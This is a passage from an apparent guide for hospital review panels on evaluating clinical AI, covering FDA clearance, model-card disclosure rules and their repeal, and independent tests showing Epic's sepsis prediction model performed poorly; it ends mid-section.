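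Two other FDA routes are more demanding. Under De Novo classification, the FDA reviews new low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Under premarket approval, the vendor of a high-risk device must demonstrate its safety and effectiveness directly. UC Davis therefore asks which route a model took, not just whether the FDA reviewed it.

FDA clearance means that the vendor may sell the product for its stated use and that FDA staff examined the submission. The vendor supplied most of the evidence, but knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so review panels have somewhat more reason to trust the figures in a submission than those in a sales presentation.

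*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices on the agency's list up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices (56%), stated that the vendor had done no such study for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the remaining 180. Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had a randomised one. Fewer than a third of the 505 had results broken down by sex.

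The FDA has added hundreds of devices to its list since then, so these shares may have changed. A public summary can also omit a study that the FDA saw. Still, a panel should not assume that anyone has tried an FDA-cleared device on live patients. The summary is usually free on the FDA's website and takes a few minutes to read. A reviewer should look up the intended use, the number of test patients and the hospitals they came from, and ask the vendor for whatever is missing. A clearance based on tests in adults gives a hospital little evidence that the software will work in children.

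Vendors and panels also now have less official advice on clinical testing. Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The guidance listed three things to establish: that the software's output has a real connection to the condition, that the software computes that output correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. A panel can still use these three tests. The guidance did not bind vendors, and its withdrawal does not change the legal standard for clearance.

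### Software that the FDA does not review

Much of the decision-support software in hospitals never goes through clearance. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some of it out of the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) both go through the criteria. To qualify, software must meet all four:

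1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software for patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

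The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had attacked as stricter than the law. Among other changes, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. It also points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

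Whether AI software needs clearance therefore depends on what it takes in, whom it advises and how much it explains, so a hospital cannot look up one answer for all AI. The fourth criterion is hard to apply to machine learning. A model may combine a hundred inputs into a single risk score, and a doctor cannot tell from a list of the five most influential ones why a patient scored 40% and not 20%. Vendors and regulators can reasonably disagree about whether such a list is enough to meet the criterion.

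When a vendor tells a panel that its product is "not a device", this is usually the vendor's own reading of the law. That reading may be correct, but it is not evidence that the model works, because it means the FDA has not reviewed the model's accuracy. A reviewer can ask the vendor to explain in writing how the product meets each criterion. The panel can also test the fourth criterion by having the vendor show a few of the hospital's doctors the screen that explains a recommendation, then checking whether they could use it to disagree.

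### Model cards and the federal disclosure rule

For a model without regulatory clearance, the model card is often the most informative document in the file. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a card with each model that discusses its ethical risks and reports performance separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for one group. Its examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. The proposal did not require anyone to write a card or check one.

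In late 2023, ONC turned a version of this idea into a federal rule for health records software. ONC runs a certification programme for that software, and over 96% of hospitals had certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From January 2025, a certified system that came with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", which are standard facts about how the tool was built, tested and maintained. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them all, and the rule let vendors answer "not available" for 11 of them.

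| Subject | Attributes | Vendor may answer "not available" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps to make the model fair | 2 | 0 |
| How anyone tested it on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured accuracy, fairness and effect on outcomes | 5 | 3 |
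| Monitoring, and performance on local data | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The 11 include every attribute on external validation, on performance in the hospital's own data and on whether the tool reduces deaths or other harms. The only accuracy results a vendor had to report were on data from the same source as its training data, which is the easiest test to do well on. The rule was not necessarily wrong to allow this, since ONC could not make vendors disclose studies they had never done, and an explicit "not available" tells a panel more than an omission would. But a vendor could comply fully without offering any evidence that its model worked on data from any other source.

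The rule was also limited to tools that the records vendor supplied as part of its own product. For other companies' tools, the system only had to give hospital staff somewhere to record the attributes. Certification never meant that the government had tested a model. At the proposal stage, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) explained that certification applies to the software around the decision-support tool and that the tool itself "does not get certified".

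### The repeal

ONC has abolished the requirement. It published the final deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and the rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The disclosure requirement applies until then, so hospitals have a few weeks left to save the cards for the tools they already run. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends vendors' duty to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools.

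The California Attorney General (2026) had opposed the change in February, comparing the cards to nutrition labels. At the time, ONC planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14. ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but went ahead with the change to model cards.

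Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers every change in the rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

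The point about clinicians is probably true, but it is a weak reason for repeal. ONC's rule required access only for "a limited set of identified users", not every clinician. Some commenters on the proposal argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to read about its training data, even if a doctor on a night shift does not. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal.

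The appeal to the FDA is even weaker, because many of the tools that the disclosure rule covered are decision support that falls outside FDA review. Nonalgorithmic points out that only the rule against discrimination still applies to those tools, and a model can treat every group equally while being inaccurate for all of them.

### How much a card is worth

The better argument against model cards is that vendors write them, choose what to include, and seldom face any check. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 widely used Epic models with 220 items drawn from 15 published reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the items, and the fullest covered 47%.

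The 39% figure makes the reporting look worse than it is, because 77 of the 220 items each came from a single guideline and no vendor could be expected to satisfy every guideline. Epic's specific omissions are more informative than the overall figure. Its documents consistently gave the AUROC, outcome definition, intended use and internal validation results. At most half covered external validation, uncertainty or the handling of missing data, and they often lacked results by race or sex. These gaps overlap heavily with the items that ONC later let vendors mark as unavailable.

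A newer audit found that the FDA's public summaries disclosed even less. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed about the model and its testing, and the average was 3.3 out of 17. Both audits measured completeness and did not check accuracy, so a document with invented numbers could outscore an accurate one that disclosed less.

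Model cards are still useful. A standard format lets a panel compare two sepsis models and see that one vendor tested on intensive-care patients and the other on everyone admitted. A card also records what the vendor claimed on a given date. If the vendor reported a PPV of 30% and the hospital measures 12%, the hospital can point to the written claim, whereas it is hard to hold a vendor to a salesperson's spoken assurance. A card can provide both benefits even if it is wrong, but only if someone on the panel reads it and checks the most important figures.

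Hospitals can still get this information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring fresh answers with every update to the model. Hospitals that do this should ask for more than ONC did. They could refuse "not available" as an answer on external validation, or at least make the vendor pay for a local test. They could also ask how the vendor earns money. ONC's list covered who funded a tool's development, but that would not necessarily reveal payments that depend on the tool's decisions.

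Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has such an arrangement in a pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. It pays the vendors partly out of the savings from denials. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. Staff therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

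Medicare could demand corrections because it is an enormous customer and keeps records of what its vendors do. A single hospital has much less power over a large records vendor, and a small independent hospital may have to accept the standard contract. With the federal duty gone, the hospitals with the fewest staff to test a model will also find it hardest to make the vendor describe it.

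## How a widely used sepsis model failed independent tests

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when researchers published the first independent test of it in 2021. By then the model had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, and many of them ran several hospitals. Epic included the model in its records software, so hospitals using that software did not need to connect a separate product.

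Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalized logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. The inputs include vital signs, lab results, existing illnesses and medications. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

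### The figures hospitals had

Epic's documents gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Dr Isbell, a member of Saint Louis University Hospital's sepsis committee, presented Epic's performance report for the hospital at a conference. According to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), the report gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. Isbell also said that 93% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis at the lower threshold, and 97% at the higher one. Those two figures appear to be swapped, because a higher threshold leaves more missed cases among the patients without an alert. The hospital was considering a threshold of 6 and had started collecting its own data to check whether the model performed as predicted.

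One published test had already raised some doubt. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 hospital stays at five Colorado hospitals. One author worked for Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.73, a little below Epic's range but well above the 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. At a threshold of 5, the model caught 66% of septic patients, and its PPV was 44%.

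However, the model typically reached that threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments, where many patients start their stay. Still, a panel that read this two-page paper in 2019 would have had good reason to ask Epic how often the model alerted staff before a doctor suspected sepsis.

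### The Michigan test

The University of Michigan's hospital system had a licence for the model, and Karandeep Singh chaired a committee there that oversaw machine learning. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), Singh and other Michigan researchers tested the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

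The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which Michigan used and which was within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

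That is an encounter-level count, which scores the model once per hospital stay. A prediction-level count scores every prediction separately, and the model performs much worse on it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who responded every time a score went above the threshold would need to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. A hospital that plans to show repeated alerts needs the prediction-level figure, because nurses have to deal with each alert.

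The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. They counted treatment as timely if antibiotics came before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. News reports often misdescribed this as 7% of the cases that doctors had missed. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got antibiotics on time and about 680 did not. In total, roughly 870 patients did not get timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about 21% of them.

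This is better than 7% but still poor. The hospital would have had alerts in 38 stays for each septic patient whose treatment was late, and that patient's alert might still not have come early enough to help.

### Epic's objections

Epic replied that Michigan had set the threshold too low. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses needed a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Jercich reports both objections in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

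The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds, though it does affect the number of false alarms. A higher threshold would have caught at most the same 843 cases, and probably fewer. The point about tuning is stronger, since a hospital can choose who receives alerts and what they do next. But *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an investigation by the news site STAT, describes hospitals that saw benefits only after refining the model for at least a year.

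Epic also cited the 183 patients in its defence, because the model would probably have identified them when doctors might not have. This is a fair point about the benefit, but it leaves out the 6,128 false alarms.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Wong, Otles and colleagues criticised vendors' confidential performance documents, which no outside expert had reviewed. Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. Customers with the staff to do so could therefore have checked the model, but independent researchers would have needed access to an Epic hospital.

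The most important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. No single test confirms it, so researchers need a rule for deciding who had it and when it began. Epic had counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, such as signs of infection together with failing organs, that were closer to the definitions federal health agencies use.

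If doctors never recognise a patient's sepsis, the hospital does not bill for it. The patient is then not a case under Epic's definition, but can be a missed case under Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh conceded Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

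Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 may well have been accurate for sepsis as defined by billing codes. But the company told Jercich that the model was meant to find patients who were hard to recognise and might otherwise be missed. Billing codes are a bad way to test for that, since they tend to leave out those patients.

### How one model got three scores

The Michigan test counted only the predictions made before a patient met the sepsis criteria. Doctors often act before then, so some of those predictions still came after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

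The researchers took the model's highest score from each hospital stay and compared the scores for stays with and without sepsis. They did this three times, changing only the point at which they stopped counting predictions.

An invented example shows why the stopping point matters. A patient arrives at 8:00, and her score stays at 4 or below for two hours. At 10:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into her record, and at 10:20 her score rises to 9. She meets the criteria for sepsis at 11:00, and by evening her score is 30. Another patient, who never develops sepsis, peaks at 6.

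If the researchers count every prediction up to discharge, the septic patient's highest score is 30, so the model ranks her above the other patient. If they stop when she meets the criteria at 11:00, her highest score is 9 and she still ranks above him. If they stop at 10:00, before the doctor orders anything, her highest score is 4 and she ranks below him. The AUROC is the share of such pairs that the model ranks correctly, so the same model, with the same patients, can get three different results:

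| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sensitivity and PPV are for a threshold of 6. Kamran and colleagues counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a "sign of treatment". In 85% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

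An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The PPV of 5% is also about what random alerts would achieve, since 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis.

The 0.87 is high largely because of label leakage. A patient who already has sepsis has abnormal lab results and is being treated for it, and the model uses both. A model that takes antibiotics as an input can raise a patient's score because the doctor has already prescribed them, in which case the alert is based on what the doctor already suspected. The researchers' university, the University of Michigan, made the same point in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), writing in the headline that the software "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

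Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The model also has less data earlier in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. When they made the same change, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may come from predicting earlier.

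Before patients met the sepsis criteria, a simple model with no information about treatment did almost as well as Epic's (0.60 against 0.62).

A panel usually wants to know whether a model will alert doctors to sepsis they have not yet noticed. Of the three results, 0.47 is the closest measure of this. The 0.87 would be relevant to a hospital that wanted software to count its sepsis cases after patients had gone home. The 0.62 is a mixture of the two, because it includes credit for some patients whom doctors were already treating.

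The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. A doctor who orders a lactate test may not have concluded that the patient has sepsis, and 38% of the lactate orders came from standard bundles of tests. An alert could still persuade that doctor to start antibiotics sooner. When Kamran and colleagues stopped the count only at an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. That figure is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants to speed up treatment after testing has begun, but it is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These results all come from one medical centre.

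In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in clinical care and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These results reflect the whole programme around an alert, including how staff respond to it, so they do not contradict the finding that the model itself predicted poorly at Michigan.

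### Results at other hospitals

The University of Michigan treats unusually ill patients, so the Epic sepsis model might do better elsewhere. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, published by the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people, and that the model might be most useful at hospitals with healthier patients.

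However, positive predictive value falls as a condition becomes rarer, so the model could have a higher AUROC at a hospital with little sepsis than at Michigan and still raise more false alarms for each true case.

The model performed poorly at two public emergency departments in Houston, even though sepsis was relatively uncommon there. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) covered all 145,885 adult encounters at the two departments in 2023, 3.7% of which involved sepsis. For sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, its sensitivity was about 42% and its PPV was 31%.

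The true figure is low in any case, but it is not known as precisely as 14.7% suggests. The researchers counted all 3,180 septic patients who had no alert, but only 550 of the 2,253 who had one, because the others did not develop sepsis in the six hours after it. As a share of all 5,433 septic patients, 550 is 10%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which would be 21%.

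The timing of alerts in Houston was as discouraging as in Colorado. About half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Part of the delay may come from how the hospital displayed alerts, because staff saw one only when they opened the patient's chart. The model was still much better than chance at identifying patients about to develop sepsis. A simulated random alert had a PPV of 0.4% for the same six-hour window.

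The model also had mixed results against simpler tools. Bennett and colleagues found it more accurate than the warning score in Colorado. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a later comparison with three standard checklists, in which Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds but gave less timely warnings and missed more cases. A panel deciding whether to replace a checklist needs this kind of comparison more than an AUROC alone.

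The newest large test is more favourable to Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems that ran the first version of the model silently while a second version sent the alerts. The second version did better at all four. Counting only predictions made before the onset of sepsis, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At one system, then, it did as well as Epic had originally reported, even under a clinical definition of sepsis. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was only 7% to 14% across the four systems.

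Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, have since combined the published tests of several Epic tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that their pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the uncertainty range Epic gave for its own estimate. Epic responded that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. An average also does not show how much hospitals differ, and a panel could not have predicted from either Epic's 0.83 or Michigan's 0.63 how well the model would work for its own patients.

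### Alert volume and the Michigan pause

In April 2020, more than a year before the accuracy study came out, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that the model was alerting too often, and the university paused the alerts. The hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 between three and four weeks before the nurses' report.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the numbers supported the nurses. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

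| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, but this overstates the change, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have risen to 14%. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

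The number of alerts mattered to the nurses because each one, correct or not, took time during an emergency. Michigan could react quickly because somebody listened to the nurses and had the authority to switch off the alerts.

### The hospitals that kept the first version

The pause was temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all four health systems in their study, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until they moved to the second. Michigan's data on the second version start in November 2024. Michigan was therefore still sending the first version's alerts to staff in the second half of 2024, after its own researchers had published the best-known criticism of the model in 2021 and a harsher one in early 2024.

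Other hospitals adopted the model after the criticism. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston emergency departments, switched on the first version throughout its system in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan results, although Epic had released the second version earlier that year. Ostermayer and colleagues do not explain why Harris Health chose the older version.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Four years after the Michigan study, more than half of the organisations using an Epic sepsis model still had the older one. Epic did not report how many hospitals the organisations using the first version ran, or how many of these organisations had tested the model themselves.

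Some hospitals test a model before deciding whether to use it. NewYork-Presbyterian ran Epic's model on 85,160 past encounters at eight hospitals while considering whether to base alerts on the model's scores instead of its existing rules, according to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026).

### Why hospitals adopted it

Hospitals may have adopted the sepsis model partly because Epic, as it told Becker's Hospital Review, did not charge for it. They also had a strong reason to want such a tool, because sepsis is a leading cause of death among hospital patients and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it.

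Epic also paid some hospitals that adopted its predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades. STAT found that hospitals could receive up to $1 million under this "honor roll" programme, which began in 2017. Epic confirmed that the programme was voluntary and required a sepsis prediction model, but said that hospitals could use another vendor's model or build their own. Epic's model, however, was free and already in the hospitals' software.

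Nobody has published a committee's records showing that it chose the model for the payment, so the claim that the money changed any hospital's decision is an inference. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard expert on health law, criticised the programme because adoption figures would mean less if Epic was in effect paying for adoption.

Wong, Otles and colleagues attributed the model's spread to easy integration with the records software and loose federal regulation. This is plausible, but they studied the model's predictions and did not ask hospitals why they used it.

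The claim that hospitals relied on Epic's accuracy figures is also partly an inference. Saint Louis University Hospital clearly consulted them when choosing a threshold. Before 2021, a committee that wanted published evidence could find little else except Bennett and colleagues' short paper. But some hospitals may have run their own tests without publishing them, and others may have switched the model on without looking closely at any figures.

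It is even less clear why some hospitals kept the first version. All four health systems in the 2026 study adjusted the second version using data from their own past patients before putting it into use, and a hospital with few data scientists may have put off that work. Other hospitals may have kept the old version because they saw good results with it, or because they never measured its results. Epic's count of more than 100 organisations does not distinguish between these cases.

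## Testing a model on local data before it goes live

Any hospital that runs Epic's sepsis model can test it with data it already has, by comparing the model's scores with records of which patients developed sepsis. This local validation is most useful before launch, when the hospital can still reject the model and staff have not started reacting to its alerts.

The second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022, is a good example because three groups of researchers published tests of it in 2026. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, whereas the first version had fixed weights. The second version is better, but its AUROCs in the tests ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and much of that range comes from differences in how the teams ran their tests.

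### Duke's four phases

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, reviews a model several times between its design and its everyday use. Its oversight committee was managing 52 models in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe four phases:

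1. **Model development:** the team measures the model's performance on past records.
2. **Silent evaluation:** the model scores live patients but sends no alerts to clinical staff.
3. **Effectiveness evaluation:** a small group of staff use the model, and the team compares it with an existing standard.
4. **General deployment:** the hospital uses the model widely and checks regularly whether its performance has changed.

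Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for a faster version of the process, lists the evidence that a team can submit before a model goes live. This includes results on live patients, a check of the model against the charts of a small, representative group of patients, and an assessment of missing data. The team must also consider what happens after a false alarm or a missed case, and propose criteria for updating or retiring the model. Asking for these criteria early is a good idea because it is easier to agree on a reason to switch a model off before anyone depends on it.

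The form gives no minimum sensitivity or PPV, so a team can tell from it what kind of evidence the committee wants but not what result would be good enough.

### The decision and the outcome

A hospital should first write down who will do what when a patient's score is high. If a nurse puts the patient on a watch list, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but if a doctor starts antibiotics at once, it exposes the patient to an unnecessary drug. The committee therefore needs to know the planned response before it can decide how many false alarms are too many. Health AI Partnership (2024), a network of more than 20 healthcare organisations and partners, starts its list of eight decision points with choosing the problem to solve.

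The hospital then needs a rule for deciding which patients had sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the rule matters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. From March to August 2024, the model silently scored patients in 198,494 hospital encounters. The researchers compared its scores with three standard definitions:

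| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and the scores are the same in every row. The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1, but staff would have to evaluate about 15 flagged patients to find one case, compared with nine under Sepsis-3. The number is higher mainly because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition of sepsis.

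SEP-1 suits a hospital that mainly wants to improve on Medicare's quality measure, but none of the three fits very well if the aim is to treat patients sooner. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

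At Mass General Brigham, the model's correct alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before that point. An alert can therefore count as early in a validation study even though many clinicians would already have wanted to treat the patient. But the two figures come from different patients, and it is easier to spot sepsis in a short case description than on a busy ward. A hospital that wants faster treatment can also measure how long before the doctor's first order each alert came.

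Like billing codes, Sepsis-3 can miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because researchers usually identify cases by a culture and antibiotics. Somebody has to read charts to find these patients. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to confirm that their software was applying the definitions correctly. This was a useful check, but 35 records are far too few to find rare untreated cases.

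### Pass marks

Before the test begins, the panel should write down which results would lead it to approve the model. There are so many ways to score a model that someone who wants it approved can usually find a score that looks good afterwards.

Stanford's assessment process, called FURM (fair, useful and reliable AI models), does not require testing on local data before a model goes live. It examines what a model is for, how it would fit into daily work and what impact it would have. King, Banks and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* that FURM covers model testing without setting any standard criteria, so no specific performance test determines the final decision. The same criticism applies to Duke's form.

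King and colleagues propose their own framework for public health chatbots, not for models that predict illness. At least three experts review a chatbot's answers to 100 or more relevant questions, and the team compares the results with a limit it set beforehand. The rule is clear, but 100 questions is a small test. Even if the experts find no bad answers, the true rate of bad answers could be as high as 3%.

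*AEGIS* proposes a stricter scheme for medical AI that changes over time. The scheme sets fixed minimum performance values, and a model's results against them determine whether it is approved, conditionally approved, sent for clinical review or rejected.

No single numerical pass mark suits every model, but a panel can set a different one for each. The February 2026 study by Wong and colleagues illustrates this. They tested the second Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

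| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV for sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

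All four would have approved the model if they had required an AUROC of at least 0.80. If they had instead required a PPV of at least 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, Michigan would have rejected it and MetroHealth would only just have approved it.

Michigan's low PPV follows from its other figures. Its sensitivity was 60%, its specificity was 83%, and 4.1% of the stays involved sepsis:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876, or about 13%

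MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

The panel should probably set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of false alarms for each model, and explain in writing any decision to approve a model that does not meet these limits. This leaves room for judgement but makes it harder to lower the standard without anyone noticing.

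### Which patients and predictions to count

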